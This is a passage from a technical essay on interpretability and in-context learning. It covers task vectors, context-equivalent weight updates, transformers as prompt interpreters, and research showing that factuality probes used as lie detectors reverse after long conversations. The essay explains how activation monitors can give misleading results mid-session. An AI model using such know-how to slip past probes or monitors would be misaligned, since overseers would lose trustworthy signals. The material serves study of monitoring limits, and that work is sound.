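Xiong and colleagues measured w and b for every head on a set of sample questions, averaged them, and applied the averages to new questions without any examples in the prompt. They tested four Qwen and Llama models on eight tasks, ranging from translation to school mathematics and graduate-level science questions. Their method did better overall than task vectors, function vectors and two other methods, and it substantially narrowed the performance gap between prompts with no examples and prompts with eight. A few layers and tokens mattered most, but these differed from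 task to task. This may be one reason why methods that always use the same layers and tokens give such uneven results.

### Gradient descent inside a forward pass

Knowing where a model represents a task does not explain how it inferred the task from examples. One proposal is that attention layers train a small model of their own on those examples. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) showed that this is possible for linear regression, a simple case.

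The context contains N pairs (x_i, y_i), and the task is to predict y for a new x with a linear rule, y = Ux. An ordinary training procedure would start with some U and adjust it to reduce the squared error

L(U) = (1/2N) Σ_i ‖U x_i − y_i‖².

Starting from U = 0, one step of gradient descent with step size η gives U = (η/N) Σ_i y_i x_iᵀ. The prediction for the new x is then

Ux = (η/N) Σ_i y_i (x_i · x).

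An attention layer without the exponentials in the usual formula gives each token a share equal to the dot product of its key and the query. Its output is Σ_i v_i (k_i · q). If the weights make x_i the key, y_i the value and x the query, and multiply the result by η/N, the output is the same expression, so the layer has carried out one step of gradient descent without changing any of its weights.

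For example, suppose the context contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), the new x is 3, and η = 0.4, so η/N = 0.2. The gradient step gives U = 0.2 × (2×1 + 4×2) = 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. The attention layer multiplies each key by the query to get 3 and 6, then weights the values 2 and 4 by these numbers to get 2×3 + 4×6 = 30. Scaling this by 0.2 also gives 6.

This shows only that suitable weights exist. Von Oswald and colleagues then trained a single layer of this kind on many random regression problems and found that its predictions were almost identical to those of one gradient step, even on inputs of a different scale from those in training. Stacked layers learned to do better than plain gradient descent. They describe such networks as mesa-optimisers, a term from AI safety for a trained network that itself runs an optimisation process. Here, that process optimises only the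 fit to a few data points.

Later work suggests that the original claim is too simple, even for regression. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) reports that trained transformers approach the answer at the rate of second-order methods, which use the curvature of the error as well as its slope and need far fewer steps than gradient descent. For language models, Niu and colleagues describe a continuing dispute over whether in-context learning is equivalent to gradient descent at all. Critics object that a transformer's ability to express an algorithm is weak evidence that training on text leads it to use that algorithm. Von Oswald and colleagues themselves expected their findings to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

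### A prompt rewritten as a change of weights

Without the assumptions about regression and simplified attention, *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proved that any piece of context has exactly the same effect on a transformer block as a certain small change to the block's weights.

A block consists of an attention layer followed by a layer of neurons, and the neurons begin by multiplying their input by a weight matrix W. Let x be the token that the block is processing, C the whole context, and Y any part of it, such as the note that the coding agent saved on Monday. C∖Y is the context with the note taken out. A(C, x) is the output of the attention layer for token x, and the note's contribution to this output is

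δA = A(C, x) − A(C∖Y, x).

The theorem states that we can delete Y from the context and get the same output from the block, provided that we replace W with W + ΔW, where

ΔW = (W δA) A(C∖Y, x)ᵀ / ‖A(C∖Y, x)‖².

To check this, multiply ΔW by A(C∖Y, x), which is what the neurons receive when the note is missing. The product A(C∖Y, x)ᵀ A(C∖Y, x) equals ‖A(C∖Y, x)‖² and cancels the denominator, so only W δA remains. The neurons therefore get

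(W + ΔW) A(C∖Y, x) = W A(C∖Y, x) + W δA = W A(C, x),

which is what they would have got with the note in place. The proof requires only that A(C∖Y, x) is not zero. It makes no assumption about how the attention layer works, so it also covers other kinds of layer that take in context.

Here is an example with two numbers per token. Let

W = [[2, 0], [0, 3]],

and suppose that the attention output is (1, 0) without the note and (1, 1) with it. Then:

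1. The note's contribution is δA = (1, 1) − (1, 0) = (0, 1).
2. Multiplying by W gives W δA = (0, 3).
3. The squared length of (1, 0) is 1, so ΔW is the column (0, 3) times the row (1, 0), which is [[0, 0], [3, 0]].
4. With the note and the original weights, the neurons receive W(1, 1) = (2, 3).
5. Without the note but with the new weights, they receive [[2, 0], [3, 3]] times (1, 0), which is also (2, 3).

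A matrix that is a column times a row has rank 1, the simplest kind of change to a matrix. Other matrices would also work here, since only the first column of ΔW affects the result. The formula gives the one with the smallest sum of squared entries.

Real transformer blocks also have a skip connection, which carries the attention output around the neurons and adds it back at the end. Deleting the note also changes what this connection carries, so Dherin and colleagues add δA to the block's final bias, a fixed list of numbers that the block adds to its output. This second correction has the same form as a steering vector. The rank-1 change resembles the weight edits that other researchers use to alter a single fact stored in a model. For a whole model, the theorem gives a pair of corrections for every block.

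*A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) extends the result to other token positions and later blocks, and *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (2025) extends it to the designs of the Llama and Gemma models.

### What the experiments add

Dherin and colleagues ran four experiments, all on transformers trained for linear regression. In one, a numerical check on a ten-layer model, they deleted the context, applied the corrections, and found that the blocks' outputs matched the originals to about one part in a million.

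In another experiment, they compared the implied weight changes with real ones. They gave a trained model more and more examples in its context and calculated ΔW each time. Separately, they fine-tuned the same weights by gradient descent on the same examples. Both procedures reduced the error on new questions in similar ways, and the two sets of weight changes pointed in similar directions.

The other two experiments examined ΔW more closely. With attention layers, each further example changed ΔW less than the one before, until ΔW settled. When the researchers replaced attention with a recurrent network, an older design that reads a sequence one item at a time, ΔW never settled. This may help to explain why recurrent networks are worse at in-context learning. In the last experiment, the researchers looked for a single weight change that could replace a context for any question. They calculated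 the exact ΔW for up to 100 sample questions in a one-layer model and fitted one matrix to them all. The more samples they used, the closer the model's answers to new questions came to those it gave with the full context.

### Why the equivalence does not show learning

The model attends to the note and multiplies the result by the same W as before. No computer running the model calculates ΔW, so the theorem does not show that a language model retrains itself whenever it reads a prompt. Dherin and colleagues say explicitly that the changed weights belong to a different computation, which would have given the same output.

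Each ΔW is also valid for only one token. Suppose that for another token in the same session, the attention output is (0, 1) without the note and (1, 1) with it. The neurons should again receive (2, 3). But if we reuse the matrix from the first token, they receive [[2, 0], [3, 3]] times (0, 1), which is (0, 3), the same as with the unchanged weights. The correct change for this token is [[0, 2], [0, 0]]. An exact description of a long session would therefore need a separate change for every token in every block, or about six million changes for 100,000 tokens and 60 blocks.

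The theorem holds for any weights, including those of an untrained network. If we give fifty worked examples to a network with random weights, a valid ΔW exists for every token, but the output is still nonsense. The existence of ΔW is therefore not evidence that the model has learned anything.

The same goes for their result that ΔW grows by steps of gradient descent as the context gets longer. They point out that any series of additions to a matrix can be written as such steps if the error to reduce is chosen suitably. The paper's only direct evidence that the changes amount to learning is the comparison with fine-tuning, which was limited to regression. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

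### Effective weights and actual weights

Someone who doubts the value of reading weights could still use the theorem to argue that researchers examined the weights W, but the coding agent behaved on Thursday as if its weights were W + ΔW, which nobody has examined.

The trouble with this argument is that ΔW contains nothing new, since anyone who has the original weights and the context can calculate it. The context's effect can also be written as a change to different weights. Dherin and colleagues put the whole change into the neurons (and a bias), whereas Xiong and colleagues use their identity to put it into the matrix that processes the output of the attention heads. In the example above, suppose a single head produces the attention output and half of its attention goes to the note. Then w = 1/2, b = (1/2, 1), and w(1, 0) + b = (1, 1), as required. Both descriptions are exact, and the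 real weights stay the same in both cases.

The equivalence doesn't remove the need to run the model either, because calculating ΔW requires A(C, x), which one can get only by running the model on the full context. Someone who knows W but has never seen the note cannot say what ΔW will be. This is the second premise of the worry again, that knowing the weights does not settle which algorithm the system runs.

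If the changes for one note were similar across all the tokens they affect, an inspector could summarise the note as a single change of weights and check which earlier findings it disturbs. The fitted matrix in the last of Dherin and colleagues' experiments is such a summary, but for a one-layer model that does regression. Xiong and colleagues' averages of w and b are better evidence, because they come from real language models and were fairly stable from one question to the next. However, each set of averages covered a single, well-defined task, whereas an agent's session may mix dozens.

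In the worked example, a researcher who had studied W beforehand would have reported that it doubles the first number and triples the second. That finding holds both without the note, when W outputs (2, 0), and with it, when W outputs (2, 3). The note changed what the attention layer passed to W from (1, 0) to (1, 1), which the researcher could have seen only by looking at the activations.

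## A fixed network as an interpreter of programs in its prompt

The second premise of the worry is that knowing the weights is not enough to determine which algorithm the system runs. Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved in *Ask, and It Shall Be Given* that a single transformer can compute anything a computer can, given the right prompt. Such a network is an interpreter, a program that runs other programs, so in theory its weights can determine almost nothing about which algorithm it runs.

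A function is computable if some Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, gives the right output for every input. The theorem states that there is a finite transformer Γ such that every computable function φ has a finite prompt π_φ with

answer(Γ(π_φ, x)) = φ(x) for every input x,

where "answer" picks out the final answer from the text that Γ writes. The same Γ works for all functions, and the same prompt works for all inputs to a function. Γ cannot have memorised the functions, because there are infinitely many of them and its weights are finite. Nor can the prompt be a list of answers, because a finite prompt has to cover infinitely many inputs.

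The prompt is a program for a simple machine with two tapes. Each tape is an endless row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a head pointing to one of them. The machine can halt, move a head left or right, write 0 or 1, or jump to another line of the program if the current cell contains the digit specified in the instruction.

Γ has no actual tapes. It writes down each step as it carries it out, and works out the state of the machine from this record. To find out what is in a cell, it needs to find earlier steps at which the head was in the same place. If a move to the right counts as +1 and a move to the left as −1, the head's position after i steps is the sum S_i. Attention computes averages rather than sums, so it can only supply S_i/i and 1/i. But scaling this pair of numbers to length 1 gets rid of the i:

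(S_i / i, 1 / i) → (S_i, 1) / √(S_i² + 1).

Steps with the same head position now have identical vectors, whose dot product is exactly 1. The dot product is smaller when the positions differ, so attention can distinguish those steps.

If a Turing machine can do a computation in t steps, Γ can do it in O(t log t) written steps, meaning at most a constant times t log t. For a million steps, log₂ t is about 20. The logarithm comes from simulating a machine with many tapes on a machine with two, so a computation that a two-tape machine can do in t steps takes Γ only O(t) written steps.

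### Inverting one bit

The following program turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. It uses one cell of tape A and omits Qiu and colleagues' input encoding.

| Line | Instruction | Tokens in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | If the cell contains 1, go to line 3 | A? + + + @ |
| 1 | Write 1 | A1 |
| 2 | Halt | # |
| 3 | Write 0 | A0 |
| 4 | Halt | # |

The three plus signs mean "three lines further down". Counting lines this way keeps Γ's vocabulary to 23 tokens, whereas a separate token for every line number would require an infinite vocabulary.

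| Step | Input 1 | Input 0 |
|---|---|---|
| First | Line 0: the condition holds, so Γ jumps to line 3 and writes "= + + + @" | Line 0: the condition fails, so Γ goes on to line 1 and writes "/" |
| Second | Line 3: the cell becomes 0, and Γ writes "A0" | Line 1: the cell becomes 1, and Γ writes "A1" |
| Third | Line 4: Γ writes "#" and halts | Line 2: Γ writes "#" and halts |
| Answer | 0 | 1 |

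If we swap A1 and A0 in the prompt, the same network returns every bit unchanged. Someone who knew all of Γ's weights but had not seen the prompt could not predict whether the network would return 0 or 1 for an input of 1.

### Knowing the processor but not the program

Similarly, an engineer with the full design of a processor knows exactly what the chip does with an "add" instruction, but cannot tell from the design whether a computer with that chip is running a game or payroll software. Findings about Γ's weights would still hold for every input, but they would explain very little of what people want to know about its behaviour.

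*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) suggests picturing a language model as a machine with three tapes: one for the weights, one for the prompt, and one as a workspace for the forward pass. For Γ, the weights tape contains the interpreter, and the prompt tape contains the program and the record of its execution.

Γ's behavior can be hard to predict even when both the weights and the prompt are known. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can determine, for every program and input, whether the program will halt. Since Γ can run every program, no procedure can determine, for every prompt, whether Γ will stop writing. But this only rules out a method that works in all cases. It is easy to prove that the bit-inverter halts, and software engineers verify much larger programs.

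### Hand-built weights and exact arithmetic

Γ is very different from a real language model. Qiu and colleagues set its weights by hand, assumed exact arithmetic, and used a form of attention that selects only the best match. Exactness matters because the dot products for neighbouring positions become nearly equal. For head positions 1,000 and 1,001, the dot product is only about 5 × 10⁻¹³ less than 1, a difference far too small for 32-bit arithmetic to resolve. The precision Γ needs grows only logarithmically with the length of the computation.

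Models in use have fixed precision and a limited context window. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *The Turing-Completeness of Autoregressive Transformers Relies Heavily on Context Management*, argue that many proofs of this kind, including that of Qiu and colleagues, really describe a family of ever larger or more precise models. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, proved that no single transformer with fixed precision can evaluate arithmetic expressions of unlimited length. They also showed that with ordinary attention, even at unlimited precision, changing one earlier token in an input of length n moves the model's final output by at most

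C (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where L is the number of layers and C depends on the model. In a long enough input, a single token makes almost no difference, even if the right answer depends on it.

These are good objections to calling a language model a universal computer, but they are weaker objections to comparing it with a processor. A laptop also has finite memory, so it isn't strictly a Turing machine either, and you still can't tell what it is running from its processor's design. The comparison only requires that the model can run many different programs of practical length.

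The software around a model can also supply abilities the model lacks. Cui and colleagues show that a system which summarises its old context whenever the window fills up has constant memory, however long the input. A system that adds each new token to the end of a long string, and slides the window along it, has memory proportional to the length of the input. If the software can run Python, the system is universal, meaning it can compute anything computable, whatever the model does. Qiao and colleagues proved that agents built from fixed-precision transformers, a memory and simple tools are also universal.

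The weights don't have to be hand-built, either. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) had Llama 4 simulate a Lag system, a kind of machine that works on a string of symbols. Their Lag system looks up the first two symbols in a table of rules, adds the one or two symbols it finds there to the end of the string, and moves along by one symbol. It is universal, but its table has only 1,857 rules, so the researchers could test the model on every one. Llama 4 got them all right with random sampling turned off and a system prompt found by automated trial and error. The model's input at each step is only the system prompt and two symbols, while the surrounding software stores the string, so the model doesn't need ever greater precision.

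The researchers then did the same with untrained networks that had random weights. They trained a codebook that translates the symbols into inputs to which the random network responds correctly. Universality therefore doesn't require training the network and, like the weight corrections that exist even for untrained networks, is no evidence of learning. Lewandowski and colleagues conclude that training improves programmability, meaning how easy it is to find a prompt that works.

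Training can also produce something close to a pure interpreter. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Training Transformers as a Universal Computer*, trained a transformer with 59.5 million weights to execute MicroPy, a small universal programming language. The training programs were random and meaningless, and none took more than 128 lines to execute. The model then ran human-written programs, including bit flipping, binary multiplication and a solver for logic problems, with executions of up to 7,552 lines. It got every token right on all the tasks that fitted in its context window. A scaffold kept the context short by deleting finished intermediate work. At each step the model either looks something up in the context or rewrites one expression. There are only a few kinds of lookup and rewrite, so a random sample of programs can cover them all.

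A processor can even be added to an existing language model. *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) describes how to compile exact digital circuits into a pretrained model's weights without training, and the circuits added less than 0.06% to the arithmetic the model performs. Someone inspecting the weights could find such a circuit, but would have to look in the context for its inputs.

### When trained habits override the program

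Unlike a bare interpreter, a language model has preferences among programs. Training gives it strong habits, some of them intended by its developers, such as refusing to write malware. Its weights are therefore more informative about its behaviour than Γ's are.

Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues measured how such habits interfere with executing a program in the prompt in *LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (2025). They gave 11 models programs in a simplified version of C, together with formal rules for executing them, and asked for the final values of the variables. Some programs were written by humans, with a median length of 19 lines, and others were generated by machine, with a median of 794. In one condition, the researchers swapped the meanings of familiar symbols, so that "+" meant subtraction and "<" meant "greater than". In another, they replaced the symbols with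 characters from the ancient Caucasian Albanian script, which is probably rare in most models' training data. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three of the stronger models.

| Model | Programs | Ordinary rules | Swapped meanings | New symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ 32B | Human-written | 98 | 7 | 86 |
| GPT-5-mini | Human-written | 100 | 79 | 99 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Human-written | 99 | 98 | 100 |
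| QwQ 32B | Machine-generated | 15 | 0 | 1 |
| GPT-5-mini | Machine-generated | 55 | 17 | 23 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Machine-generated | 69 | 39 | 47 |

QwQ did well with the new symbols, so it could clearly follow unfamiliar rules. It failed when "+" was given a new meaning because "+" already had one. In that case, a researcher who knew from the weights how QwQ handles "+" would have predicted its answers better than someone who had read only the prompt.

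Gemini 2.5 Pro hardly had this problem on short programs. On long ones its accuracy fell a lot, but it fell nearly as much with new symbols as with swapped meanings, so most of the drop probably reflects a general difficulty with unfamiliar rules. *Predicting Program Exit Code with LLMs and Programming Language Semantics* (2026) found that open-source models rely on what they learned in training even when they only have to predict a program's exit code. The objection from habits is therefore a good one for weaker models. But Gemini's results suggest that better models behave more like bare interpreters on this sort of task, which would make their weights less informative about what they will do.

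### A program that anyone can read

Γ also offers some comfort to people who want to inspect AI systems, because it does its computing in the open. The program is in the prompt, and every step appears in the text. It could not work otherwise: as Qiu and colleagues note, earlier research had shown that transformers without written steps cannot even tell whether a string contains an odd number of 1s. (How much real models can work out without writing anything down is a separate question.)

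A person can read a program without understanding it, though. Qiu and colleagues give a program that checks whether brackets balance. It consists entirely of jumps, head moves and single-bit writes, so few people could guess its purpose from reading it. The codebooks for random networks are even harder to understand, because they consist of inputs that mean nothing to a human. An agent's notes are usually in English, which makes them much easier to understand.

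An inspector may also see only the activations, or may not know which of several instructions the model is following. *PRISM* (2026) trains a second model to list the instructions that a frozen model is following. The second model sees only the activations from tokens that the frozen model writes, not the prompt.

### How reliably trained models follow a procedure

The theorem guarantees that a prompt exists for every computable function. It does not guarantee that a given trained model can run a given program without mistakes, and mistakes add up. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and never corrects itself, its chance of completing H steps is p^H. This falls to one half at

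H = ln(0.5) / ln(p),

which is 69 steps for p = 0.99 and 693 steps for p = 0.999.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models carry out a task when they are given all the knowledge they need and don't have to plan. The models received a dictionary that assigned numbers to common words, then a list of words whose numbers they had to add up. Without written reasoning, even very large models could not reliably add more than about six numbers in one go. With written reasoning, GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80% accuracy, Claude 4 Sonnet 432, and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. In a version with many turns, models that did not reason in writing made more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones. This was also true of larger models, but not of models trained to reason.

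*When LLMs Stop Following Steps* (Panda, Kadasi and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 open-weight models on procedures in which each step adds, subtracts, multiplies or divides two earlier results. Average accuracy fell from 63% on 5-step procedures to 20% on 95-step ones. It fell another 24 percentage points when steps needed results from up to seven steps back, rather than only the most recent ones. In many of the failures, models stopped early, skipped steps or gave no answer, rather than making simple arithmetic errors.

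On some tasks, small random errors seem to explain most of the decline in accuracy. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving disks between pegs, and labelled the disks at random so that memorised solutions were useless. As the number of moves grew, accuracy fell as expected if small errors accumulate, rather than if reasoning collapses at some point.

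A scaffold can catch slips of this kind. By the formula above, a model would need an error rate of about one in 1.4 million to have even odds of completing a million steps. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports a system that solved a 20-disk Tower of Hanoi, which takes just over a million moves, without a mistake. The system gave each move to a separate model call, had several calls vote on it, and accepted an answer once it was far enough ahead in the vote. It also discarded answers that showed signs of being unreliable. Nobody could have predicted this reliability from the weights alone, because much of it came from the voting.

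Models can also get around their weaknesses as interpreters by writing programs for a better interpreter to run. *EsoLang-Bench* (Sharma, 2026) set 80 programming problems that the best models solved perfectly in Python or JavaScript. The same models scored between 0% and 11% in deliberately awkward languages such as Brainfuck, which has only eight commands. In a follow-up, *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages* (2026), Sharma gave coding agents files to edit and a way to run their code. The strongest agents, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, often wrote Python programs to generate the Brainfuck instead of writing it themselves, then tested and corrected those programs.

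Sharma then gave weaker models some of the Python helper code that Opus had written, without any solved problems. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 mini improved sharply with no change to their weights, while Haiku 4.5 still did badly. The code supplied a method that the two improved models had not found themselves, but not every model could use it.

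## Whether internal directions keep their meaning in a long context

If an agent's prompt is too long or too strange for a person to follow, an inspector might try to read the model's activations instead. The worry's third premise is that a direction in those activations that tracks truth or a particular goal in short prompts may track something else in a long session.

The most direct test comes from Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*. They tracked a factuality probe from the start of a conversation to its end, mainly in Gemma 3 27B, an open-weight model from Google.

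They began with yes/no questions about basic science, such as whether sound can travel through a vacuum, and about the model itself, such as whether it is a large language model. The right answer was "yes" for half the questions. They gave the model each question twice, with its reply filled in as "Yes" once and "No" once, and recorded the activations at that word. This let them see how the model represents even answers it would never give. They then fitted a logistic-regression probe to separate factual answers from non-factual ones, and kept a tenth of the questions for testing.

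Let φ(q, a) be the probe's score for answer a to question q, before the score becomes a probability. If a⁺ is the factual answer and a⁻ the non-factual one, the margin over a set of questions is

margin = Σ_i [φ(q_i, a_i⁺) − φ(q_i, a_i⁻)].

Suppose the probe scores the factual answer to a single question at 2 and the false answer at −3, so the margin is 5. If the scores change to −1 and 2 after a few turns of conversation, the margin becomes −3, and the probe now ranks the false answer as more factual.

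### Opposite day

In a preliminary experiment, Lampinen and colleagues fitted the probe on questions with no earlier conversation, then tested it after a short exchange. In that exchange, the user announces that today is opposite day, and two example questions follow with inverted answers, such as "yes" to whether the Earth is larger than the sun. The announcement alone greatly weakened the separation between factual and non-factual answers, and after the two examples the separation had reversed. A probe for ethical answers reversed in the same way, and both results also appeared in Qwen3 14B.

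One explanation is that the probe had detected the answer the model is expected to give. Developers train models to answer truthfully, so in ordinary prompts the expected answer and the true answer are the same, and a probe fitted on those prompts cannot distinguish them. Lampinen and colleagues therefore included opposite-day versions of the questions in the probe's training set and refitted it. The new direction had to mark "no" as the factual answer to the question about the Earth and the sun, whether or not the prompt called for a "yes". They used this more robust probe in their main experiments.

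### Conversations that flip the probe

The researchers then replayed two conversations to Gemma as though it had written one side. The first, part of a published exchange with a different model, is about the model's own consciousness. In the second, the model describes the spiritual power of chakras and eventually calls itself a god. They included this more extreme case because its questions should have less ambiguous answers than questions about consciousness.

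The margin stayed roughly the same for general questions throughout both conversations, but went from positive to negative for questions on the topic of the conversation, such as whether the model has subjective experiences. Gemma's answers also changed. The table gives the percentage it got right, counting denials of consciousness as right.

| Questions | No conversation | Opposite day | After consciousness conversation | After chakra conversation |
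|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99.0 | 11.8 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Model identity | 90.0 | 26.7 | 86.7 | 63.3 |
| Consciousness | 86.4 | 45.5 | 36.4 | not reported |
| Chakras | 77.8 | not reported | not reported | 0 |

The bottom row is a problem for lie detection. A lie detector is most useful when a model's output is false and its activations reveal that. After the chakra conversation, Gemma answered every chakra question wrongly, and the probe tended to score the wrong answers as more factual than the right ones. Gemma still answered general questions well, and the probe still worked well on them, so a developer who checks the probe mid-session with a few standard facts could easily conclude that it is reliable.

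The consciousness conversation also shifted the scores of all answers somewhat towards non-factual. A monitor with a fixed threshold set on short prompts could therefore flag true answers even when they still score as more factual than false ones.

The choice of layer made little difference. Factuality became readable about a third of the way up the network, and the flip was present from there on. Contrast-consistent search, which uses no labels, did not help either. It looks for a direction on which the "yes" and "no" answers to a question get consistent, opposite scores. Of 100 runs, 70 found a direction that classified at least 90% of the general questions correctly with no conversation in the context. After a conversation, these directions often did worse than chance, even on general questions.

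### What makes the flip stronger or weaker

Lampinen and colleagues varied the set-up in several ways, which narrows down the possible causes. The flip occurred when Gemma was given a conversation it hadn't written, and it was similar when a researcher repeated the user's side of the consciousness conversation and let Gemma reply.

In another script, two copies of a language model argue about whether they are conscious. The margin swung back and forth as the model took each side in turn, rather than shifting gradually in one direction.

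Stories moved the probe far less than the conversations did. It hardly moved after Gemma had apparently written a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, and it moved somewhat more after a story in which a language model named Gemma becomes conscious. Strange claims in the context are therefore not enough on their own to move the probe as far as the conversations did.

A change of role can also partly undo the flip. At the end of the chakra conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user reveals that the conversation was an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions moved far back towards the correct side but didn't reach it. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions got worse, although Gemma's accuracy on them stayed at 94.8%.

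The 12B version of Gemma 3 showed similar but somewhat weaker changes, and the 4B version showed little change, perhaps because small models make less use of their context in general. These results give no reason to expect the problem to go away in larger models.

Finally, the researchers tried steering. They fitted a new direction that predicted, at the token just before the answer, whether the answer would be "yes", and pushed the activations along it. With no conversation in the context, this made Gemma more likely to say "yes" to chakra questions. After the chakra conversation, the same push made it more likely to say "no". On the consciousness questions, the push shifted the answers the same way before and after. Steering that works in one long context therefore may not work in another.

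The study has limits, most of which the researchers point out. They tested only a few concepts, and they used only a few conversations because each one needs its own set of questions. The main probe reads activations after the answer is already in place, so there is no simple way to check whether the factuality direction affects answers. Asking the question may itself shift the model's role. Above all, they did not find the mechanism behind the flip.

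### Structure that exists only in the prompt

A simpler task shows how context can rearrange activations. *ICLR* (Park, Lee and colleagues, 2025) placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple", "sand" and "math", on a four-by-four grid. It then gave Llama 3.1 8B a string of words from a random walk on the grid, in which each step moved to a neighbouring word. The model had to predict a possible next word without ever seeing the grid.

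To see how the model represented the words, the researchers averaged each word's activations over a stretch of recent text and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. With enough context, the plot looked like the grid. In another test, the words were arranged on a ring. "Apple" and "orange" were close together in an early layer, as their meanings would suggest, but on opposite sides in a later layer, as they were on the ring.

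Park and colleagues measured the fit between activations and grid with the Dirichlet energy,

E = Σ_i,j A_ij ‖h_i − h_j‖²,

where h_i is the average activation for word i, and A_ij is 1 if words i and j are neighbours and 0 otherwise. A low energy means that neighbours have similar activations. As the context grew, the energy fell to its minimum, and shortly afterwards the model's accuracy began to rise quickly.

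Old meanings sometimes persisted. When the researchers put the days of the week on a ring in scrambled order, the model's two strongest directions still showed the ordinary week, and the scrambled order appeared only in the third and fourth. The model learned to follow the scrambled order anyway, so someone who looked only at the two strongest directions would have mispredicted what it would write.

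Park and colleagues suggest that the model reorganises its representations to do the task. The ICLR blog post *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits* offers a simpler explanation based on the pair of attention heads described earlier. Consecutive words in the walk are always neighbours, so if "bird" followed "apple" once, an induction head that predicts "bird" after the next "apple" is predicting a valid next word.

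The article tested this by switching off heads in the same Llama model:

| Heads switched off | Accuracy (about) | Grid in the activations |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | Clear |
| 32 top induction heads | 0.40 | Still there |
| 32 top previous-token heads | 0.30 | Disrupted |
| 32 random other heads | 0.85 | Not reported |

Previous-token heads, the first half of the induction mechanism, mix information about each word into the next one. Over a long walk, every word gets mixed with all its neighbours, so the average for word i becomes roughly

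ẽ_i = e_i + (the average of e_j over the neighbours j of i).

In the article, applying this step once to 16 random vectors produced a clear grid. On this account, the grid is a by-product of how the model does the task. The account is incomplete because previous-token heads are active from the start but the grid appears late.

The model may also use this by-product. jackransome, in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the small set of directions containing the grid, and accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%. Removing random directions had no such effect. But the model may only be able to use the structure for this one purpose. Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, found similar grids in Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 models. When those models had to apply a rule such as "go two steps down the grid",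 they mostly failed, although several did much better when the prompt listed each word's coordinates. A pattern found in the activations may therefore have little influence on what the model does next.

A well-known mechanism can account for much of this rearrangement. The meaning of a position in activation space changed with the context, but the attention heads that changed it were doing the same job as before. This supports the view that findings about mechanisms last longer than findings about what activations represent. However, the evidence comes from a task that copying alone can solve, and nobody has traced the flip in the chakra conversation to particular heads.

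### Features that ignore the order of the text

A probe looks for one property that the researcher has chosen in advance. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are a popular tool for finding thousands of features at once. An SAE approximates the activations x_t at token t as D z_t. Each column of D is the direction of one feature, and z_t is a list of feature strengths that are nearly all zero. In the standard form, training adjusts D and the encoder that produces z_t to minimise

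Σ_t ( ‖x_t − D z_t‖² + λ R(z_t) ),

where R is a penalty for using too many features and λ sets its weight.

Each token has its own term in this sum, and no term links one token to the next. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, show that minimising the sum amounts to assuming

P(z₁, …, z_T) = P(z₁) × P(z₂) × … × P(z_T),

with the same distribution P at every token. The features at one token would then carry no information about those at the next, and a token deep into a document would need about as many features as one near the start.

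Neither holds for real text. In two language models, the number of dimensions needed to describe the activations grew steadily as the text went on. The preceding 500 tokens could account for up to 80% of the variance in a token's activations. When an SAE is allowed too few features for such dense activations, it splits a smooth structure into pieces and assigns different features to nearby points.

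Lubana and colleagues propose an alternative, the Temporal Feature Analyzer, which splits the activations into two parts:

x_t ≈ D z_p,t + D z_n,t.

It works as follows:

1. An attention layer looks back over the earlier tokens and computes z_p,t, the part that the context makes predictable.
2. The analyzer subtracts D z_p,t from x_t.
3. An ordinary SAE describes what is left as z_n,t, the part that is new at this token. Only this part has to be sparse.

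In the coding agent's session, the predictable part might reflect that the agent is still fixing the header parser, while the new part reflects the error code it has just read.

The analyzer reconstructed activations about as accurately as the best standard SAEs, and its predictable part captured structure that they missed. On a scale from 0 to 1, the predictable part's similarity to the slowly changing component of the activations was 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for three kinds of SAE. In stories, it grouped words by the event they belonged to, whereas the SAEs mostly grouped occurrences of the same word. It also handled sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is a verb. On the random-walk task, it showed the grid clearly, while the SAEs showed it only partly. The researchers then swapped in a different word's predictable code to try to make the model continue as if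 the walk had reached that word. This worked for four of nine words.

In chat transcripts, the predictable part also separated the user's words from the assistant's. This is promising for the problem of flipped probes, because a role that a model maintains across tokens should appear in the predictable part. But Lubana and colleagues did not track factuality through a conversation, and a signal can persist smoothly over a long text while its meaning changes.

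The method also has assumptions of its own. It treats the new part as independent from token to token, which Lubana and colleagues admit may be wrong, and it worked best in the middle layers. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, point out that it adds about a billion parameters, and report that it reconstructs activations less accurately than their own design. That design gives each feature j a learned persistence λ_j between 0 and 1:

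h_j,t = λ_j h_j,t−1 + (1 − λ_j) a_j,t,

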